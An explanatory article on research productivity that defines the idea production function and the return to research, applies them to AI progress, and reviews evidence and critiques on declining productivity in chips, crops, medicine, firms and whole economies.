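# Research productivity in AI compared with other fields: what a dollar of research buys, and whether it is buying more

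## What is research productivity, and how is it calculated?

Research productivity is the amount of technological progress that a given amount of research effort produces. Economists use it to compare different fields and to track each field over time. For example, they estimate how much a year's work by one researcher improves computer chips, crops or medicines, and whether it improves them as much as it did fifty years ago. The concept is part of the theory of economic growth, which treats new ideas as something people and equipment produce at a cost, like other goods. In the last few years, economists and AI researchers have applied it to artificial intelligence, where research spending has grown very quickly and AI systems now do some of the research.

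### Growth divided by effort

The calculation begins from an identity:

growth rate of a technology = research productivity × research effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat long-run growth as research productivity multiplied by research effort, which they measure as the effective number of researchers. Growth is proportional, such as the yearly percentage gain in a crop's yield. Research productivity is therefore the growth rate divided by research effort, which is so far an accounting definition and not a theory.

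A hypothetical technology improves by 10 percent every year for thirty years, while the number of people working on it doubles every ten years.

| Year | Research effort | Growth per year | Research productivity (growth per unit of effort) | Level of the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 10% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2 | 10% | 5% | 2.6 |
| 20 | 4 | 10% | 2.5% | 6.7 |
| 30 | 8 | 10% | 1.25% | 17.4 |

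By year 30, it takes eight researchers to produce the growth that one produced at the start, so research productivity has halved every ten years, though a user of this technology would see no sign of trouble. Computer chips are the best-known real case. Bloom and colleagues estimate that keeping chip density doubling on schedule takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

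The result depends on whether growth is measured in proportional or absolute terms. In year 30 the technology gains 10 percent of 17.4, or 1.74 of the original units, so each of the eight researchers adds about 0.22 units, compared with 0.1 for the lone researcher in year 0. Measured in these units, productivity has more than doubled. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods from the research institute Epoch AI, proposes using the scale on which exponentially growing effort should eventually lead to exponentially growing technology. The choice is fairly natural for crop yields or chip density, but for a quantity with no natural unit, it may be unclear whether to track the raw number, its logarithm or its exponential, and that choice can change the conclusion about productivity.

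### From spending to effort

Most records of research track spending, which is a poor measure of effort because prices change. If a laboratory doubles the pay of its 100 researchers, its spending on them doubles while the work they do stays the same. Research productivity, calculated as progress per dollar, would then appear to halve because of the pay rise. Bloom and colleagues correct for this by dividing spending by researchers' wages, which gives roughly the number of researchers.

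Adjusting research spending for wages alone is not enough for AI, because AI laboratories also buy computing, and its price has moved in the opposite direction from wages. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists and AI researchers on whether AI could accelerate its own development, gives a general correction, in which the growth of research effort equals the growth of spending minus the growth of an index of input prices, with each price weighted by its share of spending. Suppose a laboratory spends half its budget on staff and half on computing, wages rise 10 percent a year, and the price of a unit of computing falls 30 percent. The index falls by 10 percent. If spending rises 50 percent, effort rises by roughly 60 percent (the subtraction is exact only for continuously compounded rates). An analyst who adjusted for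 wages alone would calculate a 40 percent rise in effort and so overstate research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues know of no ready-made price index that fits AI research.

Spending shares are reasonable weights if laboratories divide their budgets well. A laboratory that got more research from its last dollar of computing than from its last dollar of salaries would do well to move money from salaries to computing until the two dollars bought the same amount. At that point, an input's share of the budget equals the percentage by which effort rises when the laboratory has 1 percent more of that input. This assumes that managers know what each input is worth. If they are wrong, their budgets still reflect what they believe, which is weaker evidence.

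Even after adjusting research spending for inflation in research costs, one must decide whose spending to count. Erdil and colleagues use computer chess as an example. One could count only the people who work on the leading chess programs, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count can grow far faster than the broad one because it starts near zero. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, for which a long historical series exists, but generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to the fall, and they could not construct a series for all the research involved. Erdil and colleagues also point out that the last researcher a growing field hires may be less able than the average one, so even a well-deflated budget can overstate the increase in effort.

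### The idea production function

To say why research productivity falls, one needs a theory of how effort turns into progress. The usual one goes back to the economist Charles Jones. Earlier models of growth implied that an economy with twice as many researchers should grow about twice as fast. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicted this, and proposed a modified model. Its core is an equation that economists call the idea production function. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units, it reads:

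dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, and dA/dt is the amount by which that level rises per unit of time. L is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) governs how much more progress comes from more effort at a given moment, and β (beta) governs how the level already reached affects the next step. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = L^λ · A^(−β)

Dividing once more, by L, gives research productivity:

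research productivity = L^(λ−1) · A^(−β)

Research productivity can fall in two ways. The first is crowding, where some researchers duplicate one another's work or race for the same discovery. If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers produce less than twice the growth. With λ at 0.5, doubling effort raises the growth rate by 41 percent and lowers research productivity by 29 percent. The second is that ideas become harder to find as the technology advances, which corresponds to a β above 0. With β at 0.5, a technology that has become four times as good grows half as fast for the same effort.

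Crowding depends on how many people are working now, so a field that cut half its researchers would see the productivity of the rest rise. The cut would not offset the effect of a β above 0, because the easy discoveries have already been made. When β is exactly 0, past progress neither helps nor hinders, and constant effort yields constant growth. A negative β would mean that each advance speeds up the next, so growth would accelerate even with a fixed research staff.

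A steady record is not enough to separate crowding from harder ideas. The invented technology in the table fits the equation equally well with λ = 1 and β = 0.73, where harder ideas account for the whole fall in productivity, and with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.36, where crowding accounts for half of it (in logarithms). Telling them apart takes a fairly long record in which effort speeds up and slows down. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, even with perfect data, determining the equation requires the level of the technology at four or more dates, and random noise raises that number. Two reviews they cite, which pool many earlier estimates, found mild diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas and fairly strong ones to putting in more effort at the same time.

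### The return to research

A long-run question remains: if effort keeps doubling, how far does the technology get? The answer depends on the ratio of the two exponents, which economists call the return to research:

r = λ/β

The ratio r = λ/β is the number of times the technology eventually doubles for each doubling of research effort. If a field permanently doubles its effort, the technology's growth rate first rises by a factor of 2^λ. As the technology advances beyond where it would have been, ideas become harder to find and growth slows again. Solving the equation for constant effort L shows that, after a long time, the level of the technology is proportional to L^(λ/β), so doubling effort raises it by a factor of 2^r over what it would otherwise have been. The ratio makes sense only when β is positive, and r grows without limit as β approaches 0.

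What makes r so widely used is that one can estimate it without knowing λ or β. Suppose the technology grows at a steady rate. Then L^λ · A^(−β) must stay constant, which means that the push from growing effort exactly cancels the drag from harder ideas:

λ × growth rate of effort = β × growth rate of the technology

Rearranging gives

r = λ/β = growth rate of the technology ÷ growth rate of effort

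For the technology in the table, effort doubles every ten years. The level rises 2.6-fold in the same time, which is 1.4 doublings, so r is about 1.4.

This shortcut assumes steady growth and can mislead without it. In a field with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the true r is 2, so steady growth in effort of 5 percent a year goes with growth in the technology of 10 percent. If the growth of effort then jumps to 20 percent, the technology will, under the equation, eventually grow at 40 percent a year, but the change is gradual. In the first months the technology still grows at about 10 percent, and the ratio gives an r of 0.5. After ten years its growth has reached 28 percent and the ratio is 1.4, which is still too low. The shortcut therefore understates r in a field that has just had a surge of investment and overstates it in one where the growth of effort has just slowed. Erdil and colleagues show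 that it can also come close without steady growth, provided that effort keeps rising and λ is large enough; with a small λ it can mislead badly. They recommend it for rough estimates only. Cunningham and colleagues accept it for AI's past, reasoning that algorithms have improved at a fairly even pace, but do not expect it to hold if AI begins to accelerate its own development.

Research productivity can fall quickly even in a field where the return to research is high. Suppose there are two more invented fields, both free of crowding (λ = 1). In the fast field, β is 0.2, so r is 5; effort grows by 10 percent a year and the technology by 50 percent. In the slow field, β is 2, so r is 0.5; effort grows by 2 percent a year and the technology by 1 percent. Research productivity falls by 10 percent a year in the fast field and by only 2 percent in the slow one. But each doubling of effort in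 the fast field, which takes about seven years, makes the technology 32 times as good, while a doubling in the slow field takes 35 years and improves the technology by 41 percent.

When growth is steady, research productivity falls at the same rate that effort rises, whatever the value of r. A steep fall may therefore mostly reflect a field's rapid expansion. Research productivity is the right measure for comparing how much growth one more researcher's worth of effort produces today with how much it produced thirty years ago, but r is a better guide to whether continued expansion will be worthwhile.

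The return to research matters even more when a technology can supply some of its own research effort. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, AI progress can accelerate without growth in outside inputs only if the product of three terms exceeds 1: the return to research (r), how much research effort responds to more capable AI, and how much AI capability responds to better algorithms.

### What the symbols stand for in AI

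In work on AI, the technology A is most often algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If reaching a given level of capability took 100 units of training compute last year and takes 25 this year, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold.

Research effort consists of the researchers' own work, experimental compute and AI labour. Experimental compute is the computing used for research runs that do not produce a released model, such as small-scale trials of a new method. AI labour is the computing that laboratories use to run existing AI systems on research tasks. Research effort excludes the compute used to train the released model, because that compute raises capability directly. A company can build a more capable model with last year's methods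 and a larger training run. An analyst who divides the whole gain in capability by research effort will therefore credit the researchers with improvements that came from additional training compute.

Research productivity also differs from the productivity of people who use AI at work. Uplift is the factor by which AI tools multiply the output of the researchers who use them. Cunningham and colleagues note that research output tends to rise by less than the uplift on human tasks, because human labour is only one input to research. Suppose salaries make up a third of research spending and AI tools double what each researcher gets done, while experimental compute stays the same. If each input's contribution follows its share of spending, total effort rises by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 26 percent. Crowding reduces the effect on progress further. With λ at 0.5, the growth rate rises by 12 percent.

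Whether research productivity appears to rise or fall can depend on whether AI labour is counted as research effort. Suppose a laboratory keeps the same staff but buys enough AI labour to raise its total effort by 50 percent, and its algorithms improve by 50 percent a year, up from 40 percent. Progress per human researcher rises by a quarter, while progress per unit of total effort falls by a sixth. Cunningham and colleagues count AI labour as effort, so by their measure the laboratory's research productivity has fallen, even though each researcher could truthfully report getting more done.

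## How far has research productivity fallen in other fields?

Some fields outside AI have records of research effort and results that go back forty years or more. Bloom and colleagues chose computer chips, four crops and several areas of medicine because they had good records of both, and added a broader sample of companies and the US economy as a whole. They compiled 21 series, some of which measure the same field in two ways. Research productivity fell in 20 of the 21, and in most of them it halved in 20 years or less.

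### The US economy

For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues measure progress by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. They measure effort by dividing US investment in "intellectual property products" by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. The investment category comes from the national accounts and consists mostly of research and development (R&D), but also includes software, books, music and films.

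Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3 percent a year, while growth in total factor productivity slowed to a little over half its 1930s rate. If research productivity had stayed constant, growth would have risen 23-fold too. The rise in effort and the slowdown in growth together amount to a 41-fold fall in research productivity, or just over 5 percent a year. In the 1990s, however, growth increased proportionally more than effort did, and research productivity rose slightly above its 1980s level.

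These figures leave out research done in other countries, which also benefits the United States. Total factor productivity can also grow for reasons unrelated to research, for example when workers move to better-run companies. Bloom and colleagues think that reasonable corrections would still leave a steep fall in research productivity.

Economy-wide figures for research productivity can hide what happens to individual products. Suppose an economy makes 100 products and has ten researchers working on each. Later it makes 1,000 products, still with ten researchers on each, and every product improves as fast as before. Total research has grown tenfold but the economy grows no faster, so research productivity appears to have fallen by 90 percent, even though each team of ten achieves as much as before. In the late 1990s, several economists built models of this kind to explain the national figures.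 Testing these models requires following individual products over time, which is the purpose of the narrower case studies.

### Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues assume a constant growth rate from 1971 to 2014 instead of measuring growth year by year. The rate they use is 35 percent a year, continuously compounded, which is a rise of about 41 percent from one year to the next. If Moore's law has slowed recently, research productivity has fallen further than they calculate.

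To measure research effort, Bloom and colleagues added up the R&D spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment from around the world. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, which also do a lot of other research, they used the share of each company's patents that concern semiconductors to estimate how much of its spending to count. After dividing by the wages of highly educated workers, they found that effort had risen 18-fold.

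If research effort in 1971 is set to 1, research productivity was 35 percent growth per unit of effort in 1971 and 35 ÷ 18, or 1.9 percent, in 2014. That is an average fall of 6.8 percent a year over 43 years, so research productivity halved about every ten years.

The same numbers give β, the exponent for harder ideas. Bloom and colleagues leave crowding out of their main estimates (they set λ to 1), partly because dividing spending by wages already gives less weight to less able, lower-paid researchers. Research productivity then depends only on the level of the technology, and

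β = rate at which research productivity falls ÷ growth rate of the technology = 6.8 ÷ 35 ≈ 0.2

With λ at 1, the return to research, r, is 1/β, or about 5. Counting doublings gives the same answer. Over the 43 years, chip density doubled about 21 times and research effort doubled a little over four times, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of density. Because growth was steady, this ratio would hold even if crowding were important.

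How far productivity fell depends on whose research is counted. In the most conservative version, Bloom and colleagues scale down each firm's spending by the share of its patents that are for semiconductors. This greatly reduces the spending counted for Intel, whose share fell from 75 percent in 1970 to 8 percent in 2010. Effort then rises only eightfold, productivity falls by 4.8 percent a year, and r is about 7. In a broader version, they count all the research of specialist semiconductor firms but give less weight to conglomerates and to newer firms that make memory chips or chips for cars and televisions. Effort then rises 26-fold, and r is about 4.6.

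Intel's research alone grew 347-fold, and using that figure would lower r to 2.6. But Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so the figure mostly reflects one company's growth from a very small start. Any count that misses early research also overstates growth, which is why Bloom and colleagues included once-important firms such as Fairchild. Ideas borrowed from other fields, such as materials science, would generally make chip research look more productive than it was. They could explain the measured fall only if chipmakers had borrowed more in the early years than later, and Bloom and colleagues know of no evidence for that.

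### Crops

Bloom and colleagues measure progress in corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat by the growth of the average US yield per acre, smoothed to remove the effects of weather. Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5 percent a year. Much of the gain in corn came from planting more densely. According to the New Things Under the Sun review *Micro and macro evidence on the productivity of R&D over time*, a corn plant in Iowa produces about as much grain as it did in 1963, but farmers now fit more than twice as many plants on an acre.

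Effort is public and private US spending on research into each crop, again divided by wages. The narrow measure counts only research on improving seeds through cross-breeding and genetic modification. The broad measure adds research on crop protection, such as herbicides and pesticides. The table gives the changes between 1969 and 2009 for the narrow measure. The middle column can be calculated from the other two, because the change in research productivity is the change in growth divided by the change in effort.

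| Crop | Research effort | Yearly yield growth | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23 times as high | 0.4 times as high | down 52-fold |
| Soybeans | 23 times as high | 1.3 times as high | down 19-fold |
| Cotton | 11 times as high | 2.8 times as high | down 4-fold |
| Wheat | 6 times as high | 0.5 times as high | down 12-fold |

Corn and soybean research expanded equally fast, but research productivity fell almost three times as much in corn because corn yields also grew more slowly. Part of the slowdown in corn and wheat comes from measuring growth in percentages. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues point out in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that yields have risen by a similar number of bushels or pounds each year. When a yield growing this way has doubled, its percentage growth rate has halved.

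Cotton is the one exception among the 21 series. When Bloom and colleagues included crop protection, effort on cotton rose by only 70 percent over the forty years while yield growth nearly tripled, so research productivity rose by 1.3 percent a year. On the same measure, effort on wheat only doubled, but research productivity fell by 3.3 percent a year. New Things Under the Sun notes, however, that for years at a time research effort on cotton and wheat stayed roughly flat while yields kept growing at a constant rate, as they would if ideas had not been getting harder to find. In corn and soybeans, effort grew at least fivefold with or without crop protection, and yield growth did not keep pace.

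### Medicine

The simplest measure of progress in medicine is the number of new drugs. Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity as the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year, divided by the research effort of large pharmaceutical companies. They don't convert the number of drugs into a growth rate. They count new molecular entities, which are drugs with a new active ingredient, including biological products. Their data on effort come from an industry association that has surveyed the companies since 1970. Effort rose ninefold by 2014, or 6 percent a year, while approvals showed little trend for most of the period.

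The decline in drug research is well known in the industry as Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards. Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency*, calculated that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of R&D had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall after adjusting for inflation. The figures of Bloom and colleagues, which adjust for wages and start later, show a similar pace at first, with research productivity falling 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, or halving about every eleven years.

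After that the trend reversed. By 2014 research productivity was back up to a fifth of its 1970 level, more than double what it had been seven years earlier. At the earlier pace it would have fallen by another third. The approval counts for 2014 and 2015 were among the highest on record. Some of the recovery may be chance, since the number of approvals is small and jumps from year to year, and this comparison runs from the lowest point of the series to one of its best years. Counting approvals also gives a minor drug the same weight as a major one. Still, productivity recovered substantially after almost four decades of decline, and its fall over the whole period averages only 3.5 percent a year.

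Bloom and colleagues judge medical research by estimating the years of life it saves. US life expectancy at birth has risen fairly steadily since 1950, by about 1.8 years per decade, so they measure progress in years gained rather than percentage growth. To find the gain in life expectancy from progress against one disease, they multiply the share of all deaths it causes, the years of life lost per death, and the percentage fall in its death rate. If a disease causes a fifth of deaths, each death takes 15 years of life, and the death rate falls by 2 percent in a year, the gain is 0.2 × 15 × 0.02, or 0.06 years per person. That is 60 years of life per 1,000 people, about the yearly gain from progress against cancer in the 2000s.

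Spending on individual diseases is hard to separate, so research effort is measured by the number of scientific publications on a disease or, more narrowly, the number that report clinical trials. Between 1975 and 2006, research productivity for all cancers together fell by 0.6 percent a year when measured by publications, but by about 5 percent a year when measured by clinical trials, because the number of trials grew much faster. For breast cancer and heart disease, productivity fell clearly on both measures. Publication counts are a rough substitute for spending, because productivity would appear to fall if researchers began to divide the same work into more papers.

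The productivity of cancer research, measured in years of life saved per published trial, also rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then fell. Around 1985, each trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, that had dropped to just over one year. For breast cancer, it fell from about 16 years to less than one. Bloom and colleagues conclude that, in at least some areas, ideas may become easier to find before they become harder to find.

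### Companies in three countries

Chips, crops and diseases might be unusual, so Bloom and colleagues also examined publicly traded US companies between 1980 and 2015. They measured a company's progress by its average growth over a decade in sales, stock market value, employment or sales per employee, and its research effort by its own R&D spending divided by wages. Among the 469 companies they could follow across three decades of sales data, research productivity fell ninefold on average, or 11 percent a year. Productivity rose in about 12 percent of these companies and stayed roughly constant in about 4 percent.

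This evidence is weaker than the case studies because a company's sales depend on much besides research, and fast-growing young companies often slow down as they mature. Bloom and colleagues also excluded any decade in which a company shrank, reasoning that research was not to blame. This could have distorted the result, but when they included those decades and set growth in them to 1 percent, research productivity still fell by about 10 percent a year.

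In *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, Boeing and Hünermund (2020) applied the same method to Germany and China. The German data come from a national innovation survey covering 1992 to 2017, in which the typical company has 31 employees. The Chinese data cover larger, publicly listed companies from 2001 to 2019. In Germany, research productivity fell by between 2.4 and 7.8 percent a year, depending on how they measured progress, with an average of 5.2 percent. In China, the average decline was 23.8 percent a year. In a later essay, *Is there a slowdown in research productivity?* (2023), they write that at these rates research productivity halves in 13 years in Germany and in three years in China.

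The Chinese figure is high mainly because Chinese companies expanded their research so quickly. Their research effort grew by 21 to 24 percent a year, and the share of listed companies doing any R&D rose from 40 to 91 percent between the two decades. To keep research productivity constant, their sales and employment would have had to grow several times faster in the second decade than in the first. Boeing and Hünermund warn against projecting this fall in productivity into the future. The fall slowed to 7.3 percent a year between the first and second halves of the 2010s, which they interpret as a sign that China is approaching the research frontier. In Germany, effort grew by only 1.5 to 4.9 percent a year. On three of the four measures, German research productivity fell faster than effort rose, which indicates that the companies' growth was slowing as well.

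### Where the return to research is highest

The table collects the US results of Bloom and colleagues. The half-life is the time research productivity takes to halve. The last column gives the return to research, which here is 1/β. Medicine has no β because its progress is measured as a number of drugs or years of life rather than as a growth rate.

| Field and measure | Period | Change in research productivity per year | Half-life (years) | β | r |
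|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn, seed research | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7 | 7.2 | 0.1 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 11 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Soybeans, seed research | 1969–2009 | −7.3% | 9 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −4.4% | 16 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
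| Cotton, seed research | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 21 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | none | −0.9 | none |
| Wheat, seed research | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 11 | 6.8 | 0.1 |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −3.3% | 21 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 | – | – |
| All cancers, per publication | 1975–2006 | −0.6% | 116 | – | – |
| All cancers, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | −5.1% | 14 | – | – |
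| Breast cancer, per publication | 1975–2006 | −6.8% | 10 | – | – |
| Breast cancer, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | −10.1% | 7 | – | – |
| Heart disease, per publication | 1968–2011 | −3.7% | 19 | – | – |
| Heart disease, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | −7.2% | 10 | – | – |
| Companies, sales | three decades | −11.1% | 6 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Companies, stock market value | three decades | −9.2% | 8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
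| Companies, employment | three decades | −14.5% | 5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Companies, sales per employee | three decades | −4.5% | 15 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

(For all cancers per trial and breast cancer per publication, Bloom and colleagues give two slightly different rates in different places. The table uses the rates that match their totals for the period.)

Semiconductors are the best-known example of falling research productivity, and the yearly fall was faster than in the economy as a whole. But they also have the lowest positive β and the highest return to research in the table. Productivity in chip research fell quickly because research effort grew quickly. Productivity in corn research fell at a similar rate on the broad measure, 6.2 percent a year, but yields grew only about 1.4 percent a year, so productivity fell far more for each percentage point of progress.

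If research effort stopped growing and there were no crowding, growth would fall to half its original rate once the technology had improved by a factor of 2^r. For chips this would take about 15 years, during which density would rise 32-fold. For the US economy it would take about 19 years, but total factor productivity would rise by only 22 percent. For corn seed research it would take ten years, and yields would rise by 10 percent.

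The value of r depends on the unit of progress, and transistor counts may overstate how much chips improve for their users. If a chip's usefulness grew only with the square root of its transistor count, r would be 2.5. That would still be more than twice the highest figure for companies and about six times the highest for any crop.

The high return helps explain why chipmakers kept expanding their research even as each researcher contributed less to growth. Another reason, Bloom and colleagues suggest, is that computer chips are useful in so many industries that demand for better ones grew fast enough to make the extra research worth its cost.

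## Do these declines show that ideas are getting harder to find?

A fall in research productivity means only that growth did not keep up with research effort. Bloom and colleagues attribute the falls to ideas becoming harder to find (a β above 0). Critics point instead to the choice of unit, errors in measuring growth or effort, and a weaker link between new ideas and economic growth. These explanations could account for a good part of the decline in the economy-wide figures, but much less of the declines in chips and crops.

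### Percentage gains and absolute gains

If a crop yield rises by the same number of bushels every year, its percentage growth rate falls. If the number of researchers stays the same, their productivity falls when measured by percentage growth but stays constant when measured by bushels added.

According to a critique of Bloom and colleagues on the blog Nintil, some technologies improve linearly, at least for a while, and others improve faster than exponentially. Bloom and colleagues could therefore be asking whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. They partly agree, writing in their abstract that ideas, "and in particular the exponential growth they imply", are getting harder to find.

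The value of β in the idea production function determines whether it matters if gains are counted in percentages or absolute units. Without crowding (λ = 1), the function is dA/dt = L · A^(1−β), so the absolute gain per unit of effort is A^(1−β). As the technology advances, this gain rises if β is below 1 and falls if β is above 1. In chips, β is about 0.2, so absolute gains per unit of effort have risen enormously even though percentage gains have fallen. In the US economy, corn and soybeans, β is well above 1, so productivity falls in either unit. Readers can check this with Bloom and colleagues' figures by multiplying the change in percentage-based productivity by the change in the level of the technology.

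| Field | Research effort | Level of the technology | Productivity in percentage gains | Productivity in absolute gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 18 times as high | 3.4 million times as high | down 18-fold | up 190,000-fold |
| US economy, 1930s–2000s | 23 times as high | 3 times as high | down 41-fold | down 14-fold |
| Corn, seed research, 1969–2009 | 23 times as high | 1.7 times as high | down 52-fold | down 30-fold |
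| Soybeans, seed research, 1969–2009 | 23 times as high | 1.6 times as high | down 19-fold | down 12-fold |

The medical series already use absolute units, and research productivity fell there too.

The case for percentages comes from growth theory. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, researchers (L) find new ideas in proportion to the ideas that already exist (A): dA/dt = δ · L · A, where δ is a constant. A fixed number of researchers then keeps the economy growing by a fixed percentage forever. Testing that claim requires percentages, and falling research productivity counts against it. Percentages also make more sense for chips. Adding as many transistors as a whole 1971 chip contained would have improved a 2014 chip by 0.00003 percent, which no customer would have noticed, even though the same absolute gain would have doubled the 1971 chip.

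Still, constant percentage growth from a fixed staff is a demanding standard. Nintil quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks we should expect constant progress from exponentially growing inputs unless there is evidence otherwise. If he is right, falling research productivity is normal in a growing field, not a sign that research has started to go wrong. Nintil also asks why the difficulty of new projects should grow faster than the power of researchers' tools. A modern particle accelerator is far more complex than Marie Curie's laboratory, but its builders have computers and better materials. β combines both effects, so a positive estimate only indicates that difficulty has grown faster than the power of the tools so far.

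### Economy-wide productivity as a measure of ideas

Economists can't observe total factor productivity directly. They infer it from labour, capital and output, so any mistake in measuring those ends up in it. Erdil and colleagues list several judgements that can change the estimate, including how much growth to credit to better education and how much labour contributes to output. Labour's contribution is usually estimated from the share of national income that goes to wages, but this gives the wrong answer if employers have a lot of market power or if the analyst omits an input such as land. For China, economists dispute the output figures themselves. One of Charles Jones's later models separates out the gains from putting workers and capital to better use, which leaves less growth to attribute to ideas and so lowers the estimated return to research.

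Erdil and colleagues also propose that any measure of research effort should, at a minimum, help explain the technology's growth better than an equation with λ = 0, in which research has no effect. Often no available measure meets this standard. They found that research inputs have remarkably little statistical power to explain the history of US total factor productivity.

Research effort rose fairly smoothly for decades while productivity growth fluctuated around a flat or slightly falling trend. An equation in which research matters a great deal and ideas quickly become harder to find (λ = 1, β = 3.4) fits this record, but so does one in which growth has nothing to do with research. The record therefore doesn't show that ideas are getting harder to find, or that research is useless. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) argue in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that a good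 fit is not evidence for the theory, because economists can always match the data by choosing a suitable β for each period or industry. As far as they know, nobody has directly tied slower growth to a larger stock of ideas.

The arithmetic behind the 41-fold fall is therefore correct, but the fall is weak evidence about its cause. Transistor counts and crop yields do not have this problem because people can observe them directly.

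### Which research counts as effort

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing spending by wages. Dividing by consumer prices instead would usually make the decline in productivity steeper, because the pay of skilled workers has risen faster than prices. Nintil tried both methods on a narrow group of companies, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the suppliers of chip-making equipment, whose spending rose about 15-fold between 1995 and 2015. Effort rose eightfold when measured with wages. Nintil calculates a rise of 8.3-fold with consumer prices, although the inflation rate it quotes, 55.5 percent over the period, would give about tenfold. By either of Nintil's figures, research productivity would have stayed constant only if these companies had spent about an eighth of what they did in 2015.

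Nintil also doubts that companies such as Broadcom and Analog Devices belong in the count of research behind Moore's law. But irrelevant research distorts the trend only if its share of the total changes. If all the research counted in 1971 was relevant, the 18-fold rise would be an illusion only if less than 6 percent of the research counted in 2014 was relevant.

Some companies may also have become worse at research. Intel's R&D spending grew 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while that of its competitor AMD grew 2.4-fold. Yet AMD's processors improved sixfold between 2016 and 2020 on a test of how fast a chip runs a single task, while Intel's improved by only 50%. Intel's spending could therefore make the whole industry look unproductive. But AMD could learn from Intel's earlier work, and it paid TSMC to make its chips, so AMD's budget leaves out much of the research it relied on. The group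 of manufacturers and suppliers that Nintil examined excludes Intel and still shows the eightfold rise.

The economy-wide figures leave out research done abroad. Including it would reduce the measured decline only if foreign research had grown more slowly than American research, which seems unlikely for recent decades, given how fast Chinese companies have expanded theirs. A smaller problem affects the chip series, where Bloom and colleagues divide foreign companies' research spending by American wages. This overstates how much Taiwanese research grew if pay rose faster in Taiwan than in the United States.

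### Less able researchers

In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimate how much the average ability of American researchers has fallen as research expanded. Using a government survey of college graduates and census data, they find that the number of researchers rose about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, while their share of the labour force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent.

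Ability does not appear in these records, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from pay. People who leave research for other graduate jobs earn less than those who stay, which suggests that researchers close to leaving are less able than average. Pay among graduates has also become more unequal since 1960, as one would expect if the expansion of colleges brought in people with a wider range of ability. Using these facts and a model in which people choose whether to go to college and then whether to do research, Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by 49 percent. The growth of college education explains this fall. The share of graduates who go into research has shrunk, which by itself slightly raised the average.

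Ekerdt and Wu show that the wage adjustment used by Bloom and colleagues does not correct for falling ability, although Bloom and colleagues expected it to. Suppose a country has 100 researchers, each with an ability of 1 and a salary of $100,000. Later it has 600 researchers with an average ability of 0.5. If pay per unit of ability stays the same, the average salary falls to $50,000 and total spending rises from $10 million to $30 million. Dividing spending by the average salary gives 600, the number of researchers, but their total ability is only 300. A correct adjustment would divide by the price of a unit of ability, but calculating that price from average pay requires knowing average ability.

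Adjusting for ability reduces the sixfold rise in research effort to roughly threefold. In Ekerdt and Wu's data, β is 1.8 if one ignores the change in ability, while their corrected growth forecast implies a β of about 1. That is a large revision, but economists' estimates differ by much more. The values that Ekerdt and Wu collect from earlier work on whole economies correspond to a β of anywhere from 0.12 to 20.

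This part of the decline is also temporary. Once researchers' share of the labour force stops rising, their average ability should stop falling, whereas a positive β keeps slowing growth as long as technology advances. Ekerdt and Wu's correction therefore raises long-run growth in income per person by about half a percentage point a year in a standard model. A later version of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, with data up to 2021, again finds that average ability halved.

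There is also some direct evidence. In a July 2026 supplement, Ekerdt and Wu compare test scores from two national surveys of young Americans, which began in 1979 and 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later survey had lower and more widely spread scores than those in the earlier one, while other workers' scores did not shift in this way. Inventors whose first patent came in the 2010s also received about 43 percent fewer citations than those whose first came in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent.

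Ekerdt and Wu caution that the inventors' results could reflect experience rather than ability. The economist Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that as knowledge accumulates, inventors make their first invention at an older age and work in larger teams. If new researchers have more to learn before they can contribute, weak early careers would be a sign that ideas are getting harder to find.

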